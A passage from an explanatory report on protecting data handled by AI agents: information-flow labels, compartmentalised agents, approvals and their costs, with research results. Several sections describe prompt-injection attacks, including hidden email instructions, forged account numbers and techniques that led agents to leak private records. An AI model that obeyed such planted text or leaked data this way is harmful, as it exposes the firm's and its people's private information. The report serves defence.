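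Some of these records are worth keeping. After a leak, an investigator needs the logs to find out what the agent read and who instructed it to. The firm can move the logs to a system that no agent can read and delete them after a fixed period. The firm should also keep the record of what outsiders have already learned. For example, the courier will still know that the July address wasn't settled even if the office agent forgets having told them.

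## Can labels that travel with the data do better than separate stores?

Separate stores protect the payroll by keeping it out of most contexts. But the owner may want an agent to read the payroll and the contracts together, for instance to work out whether the firm can afford to renew the cleaners' contract. Information-flow control allows this by letting restricted data into the context and limiting where anything the agent derives from that data can go.

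### From label to check

An ordinary program labels the data, combines the labels and checks them before a tool sends anything out or makes a change. The model takes no part in this, so an attacker can't get past the checks by persuading it that a rule doesn't apply.

In the version that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a label can list the people who may read the data. Suppose the owner and the bookkeeper may read the payroll, and the owner and the firm's lawyer may read the contracts. Only the owner is on both lists, so a summary that draws on both may go only to her:

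{owner, bookkeeper} ∩ {owner, lawyer} = {owner}.

If the agent tries to email the summary to the lawyer, the program blocks the call. Liu's audience rule treats memories the same way, and Bell and LaPadula's model combines labels on the same principle.

Another label records whether the data is trusted. One untrusted ingredient makes the whole result untrusted.

| Data | Who may read it | Trusted |
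|---|---|---|
| Payroll records | Owner, bookkeeper | Yes |
| Contracts | Owner, lawyer | Yes |
| Summary of payroll and contracts | Owner | Yes |
| Email from the cleaning company | Owner, office manager, cleaning company | No |
| Draft that uses the email and the payroll | Owner | No |

Costa and colleagues build two rules on these labels. Under the trust rule, an agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. Under the recipient rule, it may send data only to people allowed to read it. The recipient rule doesn't prevent a hijacking, but a hijacked agent still can't send salaries to a stranger. The trust rule alone would let the agent send salaries to anyone as long as no untrusted data had influenced the decision, on the assumption that the owner wanted it.

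### Label creep

Labels are weakest when the agent derives something new. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that older systems can label single variables or files, whereas a language model processes its context as one stream of tokens that may mix several sources. The safe approach is therefore to give everything the model writes the combined label of the whole context.

This label creep resembles the over-classification that spreads when analysts copy markings from one report to the next, except that the software copies a marking even when the new text uses nothing from the restricted source.

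Some arithmetic shows how quickly it happens. Suppose an agent makes n tool calls in one context, in random order, and m of them return restricted data. The first of those calls and everything after it run under a restriction, which on average affects

(n + 1) × m / (m + 1)

calls. With 20 calls, a single restricted one affects 10.5 on average, and four affect 16.8. Ten affect 19.1, but cutting those ten to five only lowers the average to 17.5, because the first restricted item does most of the damage.

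Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated the problem for teams of agents, without running any language model, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls, divided each task among five agents, and gave every agent the strictest label it had encountered so far. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, the share of calls restricted was about 5 percentage points higher if all messages went through a coordinator than if the agents communicated directly.

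The divided office has such a coordinator. Once it passes on an answer from the payroll agent, everything it handles carries the payroll's label. Direct links between agents avoid this but give the firm more connections to monitor, up to 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped, but no arrangement prevented label creep. Gregory and colleagues conclude that agent systems also need a way to lower labels.

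### Data the planning model never sees

Another remedy is to keep restricted or untrusted data out of the main context. In 2023, Willison proposed doing this with two models. A planning model calls the tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools.

CaMeL, a 2025 system that Girrens and Wang (2026) describe in *SPA*, follows this design strictly. The planning model turns the user's request into a program before the system opens any documents. As the program runs, the quarantined model extracts facts from the documents and stores them in the program's variables, which the planning model never sees. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and every tool has a policy that checks this record. The policies can be very precise, but somebody has to write each one correctly.

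Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, hides a tool result only if it would make the context's label stricter. Suppose the office manager wants to send a colleague a summary of her last three emails on Slack. The planning model calls the mail tool and gets a placeholder instead of the text. It asks the quarantined model to summarize the hidden text, gets a second placeholder, and passes that to the Slack tool. A program fills in the summary at the last moment. The planning model has chosen the tool and the recipient without seeing the emails' text, so an instruction hidden there can't change either choice. The instruction could still ruin the summary, for example by telling the quarantined model to return a blank one.

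If the manager wants a calendar entry only when an email asks for a meeting, the planning model has to learn from the hidden text whether it does. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to true or false, and the firm can choose to treat these answers as safe because an instruction can't fit into one bit. A dishonest sender can still cause the answer to be wrong.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

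| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. With checks, none succeeded against either agent, but label creep kept the ordinary agent from completing most of its banking and Slack tasks. FIDES was able to complete some of these by hiding the data. It did worse on travel tasks because many of them didn't need hidden data and GPT-4o often confused the placeholders. With o1, a stronger model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some of the remaining failures were intended. For instance, many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trust rule forbids.

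### Checking the whole plan first

FIDES does not prevent leaks through an agent's choice of actions. If an agent emails the lawyer only when a salary exceeds $100,000, anyone who sees that an email was sent learns something about the salary, whatever the email contains. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would rule out almost any outside action after the agent had read private data. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of agents, argues that the guarantee is weakest where text can serve as both data and instructions, because an agent's choices can then leak information efficiently.

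SPA, Girrens and Wang's own system, covers such leaks. For each request, the model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and a program tracks the labels through every step. Any action that depends on the salary inherits the salary's label. If the plan breaks a rule, it doesn't run, and the model can't try again.

SPA also keeps each result's label for later requests. If an attacker's account number arrives in an invoice on Monday, it is still labeled untrusted on Tuesday, when the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday".

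Girrens and Wang tested SPA with a small model, gpt-5.4-nano, on AgentDojo and on a version of it that spreads each task over several requests.

| Benchmark | Label checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| AgentDojo | On | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| Several requests | On | 0.2% | 35.3% |

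Fixing the plan in advance had already stopped almost every attack, so the labels prevented very few more here and reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. This comparison understates the labels' benefit because the attacks mostly planted instructions. Labels also protect against a forged account number, which can do harm without any instruction. On the original benchmark, however, the checks rejected about 53% of runs, usually because the plan would have passed outside data to a tool that accepts only trusted data. A plan to pay the cleaning invoice would fail the same way if it took the amount from the email.

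### Recovering from a block

An agent can't unblock a call by reading more, since each new source can only shorten the list of permitted readers. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove this for their system and describe other ways to unblock a call. The agent might complete a missing step first or get approval for that one call. An approved program might remove the sensitive parts. The agent can also do the risky reading in a disposable branch, a copy of the conversation that disappears afterward.

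As in AgentSys, the main agent fixes the form of the answer in advance, but here the answer can't include free text. If the firm has decided to accept such answers, the main agent's label doesn't change. The branch has to start with the main agent's label, because otherwise an agent that had read the payroll could open a clean branch and send the salaries from there.

Before running a call, APPA also works out what label the call would produce. This matters for a tool that reads a ledger and emails it in one step, because the agent has seen nothing confidential when the call begins.

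Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo because leading models now resist its attacks without a defense, which makes the 2025 results a starting point at best. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash on AgentThreatBench, a public set of 24 tasks, and Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office workflows. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, and the agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of the public tasks and 87% to 91% of the office workflows, depending on the model and prompt. Most of APPA's usefulness comes from its ways of recovering. With Luna, completion of the office workflows fell from 88% to 56.5% without branches and to 35.0% without suggested remedies, although still no attack succeeded.

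Two versions of FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of the office workflows and let 26% to 35% of attacks through. The comparison is unfair because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies and left out several constraints that the workflows tested. APPA's results depend on someone having described every tool accurately.

### Labels in a command shell

A command shell lets an agent run programs by typing commands. It is harder to control than a mail tool because one command can start other programs that open files and contact websites. Nobody can reliably list these effects in advance, so *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) records every file a command opens and every site it contacts, and combines their labels. It holds back changes to files until the command has finished and passed the check. It can't take back a network request, so it checks each one before sending it. It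 also stores labels with the files, so a report written today will still have its restrictions next month.

The tests compared Flowsh with a shell that could do anything but asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. Both were tested with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, with three runs of each. Flowsh needed 1.2 approvals per completed office task, compared with 6.7 for the other shell, and 0.4 compared with 9.7 on Terminal-Bench. It completed somewhat fewer tasks, with 88.2% compared with 96.1% for office tasks and 67.8% compared with 77.5% for Terminal-Bench.

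Those runs assumed an approver who never makes a mistake. Other runs had no approver and gave the attacker complete control of the model's output once the planted text reached the model. Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks but completed only 58.8% of the office tasks, with all the losses in one group.

| Data the office task needs | Completed with an approver | Completed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
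| Trusted and confidential | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Untrusted and public | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted and confidential | 21 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

The numbers are small, but they show a clear pattern in which labels cause problems only when a task mixes a stranger's text with private data, as when the office agent compares the cleaning company's email with the contract. Separate stores have trouble with the same tasks. FIDES and APPA avoid the problem by reading the stranger's text in a separate context, so they also use compartments, but only when a label requires one.

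Flowsh also applies its labels more broadly than it needs to. It counts a file as read even if a program only opens it, and it gives everything from GitHub the same label, no matter who wrote it.

### Who may lower a label

Since labels only get stricter on their own, someone has to be able to relax them. This is called declassification for secrecy labels and endorsement for trust labels. For example, the bookkeeper might endorse the account number on an invoice after checking it against her list.

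*Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, draws on older research that sorts declassification rules by what information goes out, who may release it, where and when. Each release in the system works once, for one exact text and one recipient. So the owner could approve the sentence "We would like to renew until June" for the cleaning company, and the agent couldn't reword it or use the approval again. An approval in APPA also covers a single call.

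A user won't want to approve every sentence. Prudentia, the system in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), tries to reduce the number of approvals by letting the agent take the labels into account when it plans.

Another option is to have a second model decide. *GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly the labeled parts of a context influenced the output, then asks a language model to allow or deny the action. A model can recognize that the sentence about June reveals nobody's salary, which a label can't show. But an attacker who fooled the first model may be able to fool the second, especially if both read the same text.

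*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a defense can fail when the model that decides what to share also reads the attacker's messages. The defense told an agent to verify identities and get consent before answering any request for information. Earlier attacks on it had leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of the private items. The paper's attacks leaked 43.8% to 75.6%, mainly by keeping the agent from noticing that anyone had requested information. In one attack, the researchers invited the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. In another, they asked it to clean up a list that mixed true and invented records, and the agent revealed the true ones by refusing to delete them.

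Shim and colleagues' system, FlowSeal, makes the decision outside the conversation. It labels each record with its owner, and a program intercepts every attempt to write or share something. When a decision depends on meaning, the program sends the protected records and the outgoing text to an isolated model that sees nothing else. Leaks from the shared-document attack fell from 52.2% to 0.5%. Agents completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of the other defenses. However, the attacker can still influence the outgoing text, which the isolated model reads. The tests excluded prompt injection, so they don't show whether FlowSeal could withstand an email written to fool that model.

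A safer rule lets a model refuse a release but never approve one. In Agent libOS, a model can veto a release or refer it to a person. *SafeFlow* (2026) uses a model to find evidence but does not let the model's explanation authorize a release by itself. Under this rule, a fooled model can't lower a label, but models can't relieve label creep either, so people and fixed rules have to do that.

### Do labels solve aggregation?

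*Agents That Know Too Much* compares nine ways of protecting the data that agents handle. It finds that only information-flow control covers both leakage from combining data and inference across sessions, and recommends it to anyone who can adopt just one advanced method. The survey rates the method as "emerging" and finds no benchmark that tests an agent across databases, memory, tools and other agents under one privacy policy. Its recommendation is therefore based more on how the method works than on measured results.

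The conclusion holds when at least one of the pieces carries a restriction. In the case of the expense report that revealed an employee's job hunt, if the recruiter's contact card is labeled for the employee only, the agent can't send the manager a report that draws on it. This is true even if the agent read the card last month and has been working from a note since. But the check blocks the entire report, including the restaurant bill, until the agent prepares a version that doesn't use the card.

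The intersection rule doesn't restrict a combination of pieces if none of the pieces is restricted. If the owner labels both of her coin-flip cards public, everyone can read whatever the agent concludes from them, including that the firm is moving.

Even for single items, people and models disagree about the right label. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a person and a model rated the sensitivity of the data in office tasks as low, medium or high, and agreed only 60% of the time. Reviewers examined 24 of the disagreements and sided with the person in 17 and the model in 6. Ji and colleagues had a model label tools, and its agreement with people was 0.95 overall but 0.77 for sensitivity, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

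A firm can avoid some of these judgments by labeling data by where it came from. In their tests, Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. This is easy to automate, but it records who already has the email, whether or not they should. If the bookkeeper sent the payroll to all staff by mistake, the label would let the agent send it to them again. The error also spreads, because everything derived from the email inherits its label.

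Labels also don't account for what an outsider already knows. The office agents' three answers about June, July and the Tuesdays could each have carried a label that let outsiders read it, and all three would have passed the check.

A system that keeps a history could do a little better. APPA's rules can refer to its log of earlier actions, so the owner could write a rule that blocks answers about July deliveries once any agent has mentioned the Tuesdays. But the log wouldn't include anything the competitor had learned elsewhere, such as from the landlord of the new office.

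## What does an agent lose when it sees less?

An agent with narrow access can miss facts it didn't know to look for, and it has to ask people for help more often. How much it loses depends on the task. In experiments that spread the facts needed for a decision among several agents, the group usually does much worse than one agent that has them all. But when much of the text an agent could read is irrelevant or hostile, it can do better by seeing less of it.

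### The case for broad access

In 2025 Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published the essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. According to jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), the company argues that a sub-agent has only the information the main agent gives it, and the main agent will eventually leave out a detail that matters. The risk grows in long conversations, as the user adds requirements and the sub-agents' tasks become more specialized. Ideally, then, every agent would get the full record of the work so far, including the files examined, the questions asked and the answers received.

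Suppose the owner tells the office coordinator that the firm may move in June. The coordinator asks the contracts agent to draft a renewal with the cleaning company and the mail agent to reply to the cleaners' email, but mentions the move only to the contracts agent. The draft renewal runs to the end of June, while the email says the firm would like another year. Both agents acted sensibly on the information they had, but the firm has now made two conflicting offers. Sharing the full record with both agents would have prevented this, but it would also have put the secret about the move in the context of the mail agent, which reads messages from strangers.

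The 9/11 Commission objected to need-to-know because often nobody can predict who will need a fact, which is also a reason to give agents broad access. Convenience is another reason. If the agent can't open the calendar, the office manager has to check it herself, and an agent that keeps handing work back to her doesn't save her much time.

Within days of Cognition's essay, Anthropic described its multi-agent research system, in which a lead agent splits a question among sub-agents that search in parallel. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* reports that in Anthropic's internal tests, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. The multi-agent system also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. That figure doesn't measure how many tokens dividing the work added, because a single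 agent doing the same research would also use far more tokens than a chat.

LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* argues that the two companies mostly agree, and that tasks consisting mainly of reading are easier to divide than writing tasks. Cognition has since moved in that direction. Its 2026 follow-up accepts extra agents for research or review as long as only one agent writes, according to eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026), a guide for startup founders. Under that rule, the office's payroll and contracts agents would only answer questions, and a single agent, with the same weakness as the coordinator, would send mail and make payments.

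### What a message leaves out

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to prefer one context. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context, and M the messages that agents write from it. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

which means that the messages can't contain more information about the answer than the context did. Anyone who has the full context could write the same messages and then decide exactly as the receiving agent would, so the best possible decision from C is at least as good as the best from M.

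Researchers compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs on multi-step questions, giving each the same budget of reasoning tokens. The single agent came first or statistically tied for first at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for useful reasoning. Some margins were narrow. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% and the best multi-agent design, a debate, averaged 38.0%. The researchers hid no data from the agents, so any loss came from working through messages, not from restricted access to data.

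How much information agents lose when they communicate depends on what they put in their messages. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance that the delivery matches the order. The agents can't find out whether it does by exchanging these estimates, but they can by telling each other the connector types.

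As with the owner's two cards, only the combination reveals anything. A boundary between two agents blocks combinations whether or not the firm would want them, so separation protected a secret in that case but prevents a useful answer here.

Chu and Shen tested three models on 60 orders with several such specifications. Pooling the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 cases. Sending the specifications themselves to a final model gave it in all 60. The loss can be calculated in advance as

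I(Y; U | S, P),

where U is all the agents' private evidence, S is what they all know, and P is the set of their exact probabilities. It measures what the evidence could still reveal about the answer to someone who already has the probabilities. In a separate test with nine settings, the extra error of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model came within 0.03 bits of the calculated loss.

So a payroll agent that replies "probably" when asked whether the firm can afford the cleaners is discreet but may be useless. The contracts agent could instead send the payroll agent the cleaners' price and get back a yes or no. In another test, Chu and Shen found that asking a precise question worked well. One agent held a table of up to 64 yes-or-no decisions, and a second agent knew which entry mattered. With messages limited to 64 tokens, two Qwen models answered 74 of 100 questions correctly when the first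 agent sent as much of the table as would fit, and all 100 when the second agent first asked for the entry it needed. Using a compact code to fit the whole table into the message worked just as well, but disclosed every entry instead of one.

That supports using compartments, as long as the agent knows what to ask and remembers to ask it. A small Gemma model left the entry out of its request in 32 of 50 exchanges.

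### When nobody knows what to ask

Psychologists have long studied groups whose members each hold a fact the others lack. In a "hidden profile" task, the facts everyone has point to a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling the facts that not everyone has. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for language models.

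In one scenario, four agents choose whether to evacuate people to a hill or to one of two towns. They all know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to the hill, and that the towns have supplies or shelter. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. The river is just below the bridge to one town, and a dam upstream is about to release water. A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the other town, and a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out both towns, so people should go up the hill.

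Across 15 models, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. In small samples of tasks, discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. Human groups had similar trouble on three of the tasks, scoring 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

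The agents could reason well enough once the facts had been shared. Li and colleagues tried two remedies on 18 of the tasks. In one, each agent disclosed everything it knew in its first message. In the other, each agent shared one or two facts in each of two rounds, gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and summarized the evidence before voting.

| Model | Free discussion | Full disclosure | Short structured exchange |
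|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 92.6% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 98.2% | 72.7% |

The structured exchange is more useful to a firm than full disclosure, which removes the compartments, because a payroll agent could share two relevant figures and keep the rest private. But the exchange may work less well outside the test. Each agent in the evacuation task has only one private fact, so sharing a few facts could easily reveal that fact.

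These scores are weak evidence of how often ordinary work goes wrong. The researchers kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents nearly always failed it when they had partial facts. They also didn't tell the agents that each had different facts, whereas an office coordinator would know that the payroll agent has the payroll data.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, did tell the agents. They gave 11 models 32 kinds of puzzle, such as finding a route or satisfying a list of constraints. Each model worked once alone with all the facts and once as two copies that held different facts and could exchange up to 50 messages. The weakest models succeeded about half as often in pairs as they did alone. The loss shrank steadily as models became more capable, but even the strongest, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse in pairs.

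In the conversations that failed, agents often invented facts, didn't ask their partner for missing information, answered without combining the two halves, or accepted an answer without checking it. Adding an instruction against each habit recovered a substantial part of the loss. *Silo-Bench* (2026) similarly found that agents each holding part of a dataset worked out suitable ways to communicate but still failed to compute the right answer. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably lose less.

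Training can help too. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, had small models choose the best option from a table of ratings when each agent could see only some of the entries. They rewarded an agent for each bit of useful information it gave its teammates. An agent earns one bit if it shares a true rating that raises the probability a teammate assigns to the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2, and it earns nothing for repeating that rating. They also rewarded questions according to how much information a truthful reply would add. All three models they trained improved on all seven collaboration tasks they hadn't practiced, including Li and colleagues' hidden profiles.

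The trained models also disclosed more of their private evidence. That is desirable when the contracts and payroll agents talk to each other, but dangerous when an agent answers suppliers. Gurung and colleagues trained an agent to write vaguer web searches, and penalized it for much the same behavior that Chen and colleagues rewarded. A firm's agent would need to learn both to share and to withhold evidence, and to recognize who it is talking to.

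### Divided agents at work

Customer service is closer to office work than puzzles are. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) ran about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. In the divided version, one agent talked to the customer, another used the database, and a third advised on company policy. This version scored 28 points lower than a single agent on average, and it didn't measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database. When the researchers lifted the token limit for two of the combinations of model and business, the divided version at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

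Much of this may come from a design mistake. The planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools, though it needed them and they weren't secret. About three quarters of its orders to change the database weren't carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't rerun the study with it. The result is therefore weak evidence against dividing agents in general, but it shows how much harm withholding the wrong information can do.

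Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, divided software work with operating-system permissions. A planner could read the full requirements but not edit files, an executor could edit files but saw only a brief, and a verifier judged the result. On average, the team did about as well as one agent with full access. It scored 15.7 points higher on the fifth of the tasks that the single agent found hardest, and 7 to 10 points lower on the easiest three fifths. A lot got lost along the way. The planner's messages contained 79% of the crucial details in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in what the executor typed into its tools or got back from them. (The executor may have used others without repeating them.)

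A reanalysis in *Global Coherence* (2026) also found no significant difference between the team (36.0%) and the fully informed agent (31.1%). Under the benchmark's default scoring, the team scores more than twice as high, but mostly because single agents often didn't write the final sign-off.

Kim and colleagues also compared enforced permissions with roles that existed only in the agents' instructions. The success rates were statistically indistinguishable, but verifiers tried to edit the executor's work 72 times under enforcement and 256 times without it. If a firm has already decided to split a job among several agents, enforcing their permissions seems to reduce success little, if at all.

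Someone still has to decide what each agent needs, and models do this poorly. In *PerspectiveGap*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 33 models a list of roles and a shuffled set of facts, and asked them to brief each role with exactly the facts its job required. On average, the models got every role right in 17.2% of scenarios. GPT-5.5 did best, at 62.0%. The scoring is strict because one missing or unnecessary fact fails the whole scenario, but both errors matter for need-to-know. The average answer included about two facts that a role shouldn't have received, while GPT-5.5 included about one such fact for every two answers.

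### When seeing less helps

Tran and Kiela's inequality compares messages with the full context, but a model may not use all of that context well. It can overlook a fact in the middle of a long document or get distracted by irrelevant ones. If the model effectively works from a degraded version of the context, the inequality no longer guarantees that it will beat an agent that receives a short, well-chosen message.

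Chu and Shen saw a small effect of this kind. They enlarged the table of yes-or-no decisions to 1,024 entries and gave the larger Qwen model all of it in compact form. The model found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases, compared with all 25 when it received only the entry it had asked for. With eight times the reasoning allowance, it also got all 25 right from the full table, so a firm can sometimes make up for clutter by paying for more computation. In Liu's tests of the audience rule, removing other people's memories also left more room for relevant ones.

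Hostile text is a worse distraction. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, the paper on Prudentia, includes tests on WASP, a benchmark in which agents browse simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit that contain planted instructions. Prudentia hid everything that the sites' users had written. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site, and never diverted Prudentia. Hiding the text also raised the share of tasks completed in seven of eight combinations of model and site, and left it unchanged in the eighth. With o3-mini on Reddit, the share rose from 25.0% to 58.3%. But the agents only had to post a comment or upvote a post, which they could do without reading what anyone else had written, whereas the office agent has to read the cleaning company's email to answer it.

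### Counting the approvals

On AgentDojo, where tasks often depend on outside text, earlier label-based defenses lowered task completion by up to 30%. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, which shares several authors with the work on FIDES, argues that this comparison is unfair. It credited restricted agents only for tasks they finished without human help but credited unrestricted agents for every task they finished, as if a person had approved each risky action and those approvals didn't count as help.

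Many real products do stop and ask. GitHub Copilot, for example, can read files by itself in one common set-up but needs the user's approval for other tool calls. The paper therefore measures

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals each ÷ all tasks.

TCR@0 is the task completion rate (TCR) counting only work the agent did alone, while TCR@∞ allows unlimited approvals. Earlier studies compared the restricted agent's TCR@0 with the unrestricted agent's TCR@∞. The paper also counts the total approvals an agent needs on the tasks it completes.

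The table compares four agents that use OpenAI's o3-mini. The ordinary agent needs approval for every consequential action, while the others need it only for actions that break a label rule. The approval figures are averages over five runs of the whole benchmark.

| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
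| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

By this measure, labels let the agent do more by itself. Prudentia improves on FIDES by 9 percentage points because it shows the model the label on its own context and the policy for each tool. It also tells the model to write a plan before opening any hidden text, explaining why it needs the text and which actions will follow. The model can then avoid reading a stranger's email just before it has to make a payment.

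With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. When approvals were unlimited, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks and FIDES completed 75.7%. The approval count leaves out failed tasks, so an agent can lower it by failing, but a difference of 2.5 points in completion is far too small to explain a reduction of almost half.

Some of the saving comes from asking the user to endorse a source instead of approving each action. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, and each requires an action that the rules would block. The agent can ask the user to approve ten actions, or to endorse the email once as trustworthy and then carry out all ten. A busy person can more easily make one careful decision than ten, but the single decision requires more care. If the office manager endorses an email that contains a hidden instruction to pay a stranger, the agent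 may make the payment without asking again, whereas separate approvals would have shown it to her. The researchers assumed that the person always decides correctly. They counted approvals in runs without attacks, and they left the design of the approval screen to later work.

The new comparison assumes that the firm would otherwise require approval for every consequential action. If a firm already lets its agent send mail and pay bills unsupervised, adopting labels would lower its risk, but the agent would complete fewer tasks. A firm that wants a person to check payments for ordinary mistakes, such as a misread amount, would still need those approvals, because the labels check where data came from, not whether the model interpreted it correctly.

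### Access on request

One compromise is to give the agent little access at first and let it request more, with a recorded reason and an expiry time. For example, as the deadline for giving the cleaning company notice approaches, the office agent could request ten minutes of access to the manager's calendar for that week, "to check that someone can give notice". The manager approves, the agent sees that she will be on leave, and the access ends. The log records the request, the reason and her decision.

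The agent can still make the useful remark if it thinks to ask. It is more likely to ask if it can see that a calendar exists and whose it is, so a short catalog of what the firm holds should be open to more agents than the contents are. The catalog would have to omit some entries, such as a folder named after the new office.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa set out rules for such requests alongside their prices for access. The owner defines what an agent always has, what it may request, and which combinations it may never have. Under these rules, read permission lasts at most an hour and write permission at most 20 minutes, and the agent can give either back early. In a simulated example, a coding agent first reads the files to diagnose a fault, requests write permission six minutes later, and returns both permissions six minutes after that. If it had requested both at the start for 20 minutes,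 it would have held write permission more than three times as long.

The approver has to judge whether the task needs the access. The agent's stated reason is poor evidence, because an attacker's hidden text may have produced it. Parkinson and his coauthors propose showing the approver facts from the system that issues the permissions: the task the user assigned, the exact access requested, and the kinds of data the session has already touched. In their example attack, an agent assigned to summarize public reports starts requesting private code repositories. The system combines 22 of those requests into one, which makes the mismatch with the task obvious. The approver might have missed it in 22 separate requests spread over an afternoon. The recorded reason is more useful later, when a reviewer can compare it with what the agent did.

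The approver also needs authority over the information and some knowledge of the job. The manager can decide about her own calendar, but a request for salaries should go to the bookkeeper or the owner. The approver has to be reachable too, because the work stops if the bookkeeper is on vacation and requests lapse after half an hour, as they do in the simulated example.

Simply granting or refusing a request for information may be too blunt. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes answering some requests with a summary or a redacted copy. For example, a senior manager who asks for a financial report would get the figures and client names, while a junior analyst who asks for the same report would get an overview without them. The paper reports no measurements, and its approach relies on a separate reasoning system that could misjudge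 what to share. But the bookkeeper could do something similar by hand, telling the agent that $560 a month fits the budget instead of giving it access to the payroll.

Reviewers' attention is the hardest thing to supply. In the 40 sessions of TeamBench's human study, people who worked with agents often slipped into quick approval. Having a model approve work instead isn't safe either, because the study's verifiers approved 49% of the failing work on which they gave a verdict, or 22% if missing verdicts count as refusals. Requests should be rare to limit approval fatigue, so low-risk access that the agent needs every day should become permanent. A log review like the one Silverlock proposes could find such cases.

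An expiry time also doesn't stop an agent from copying data before its access ends. A hijacked agent with ten minutes of access to the payroll can copy all of it in one call, so for data like that the bookkeeper would have to approve each use or answer the question herself.
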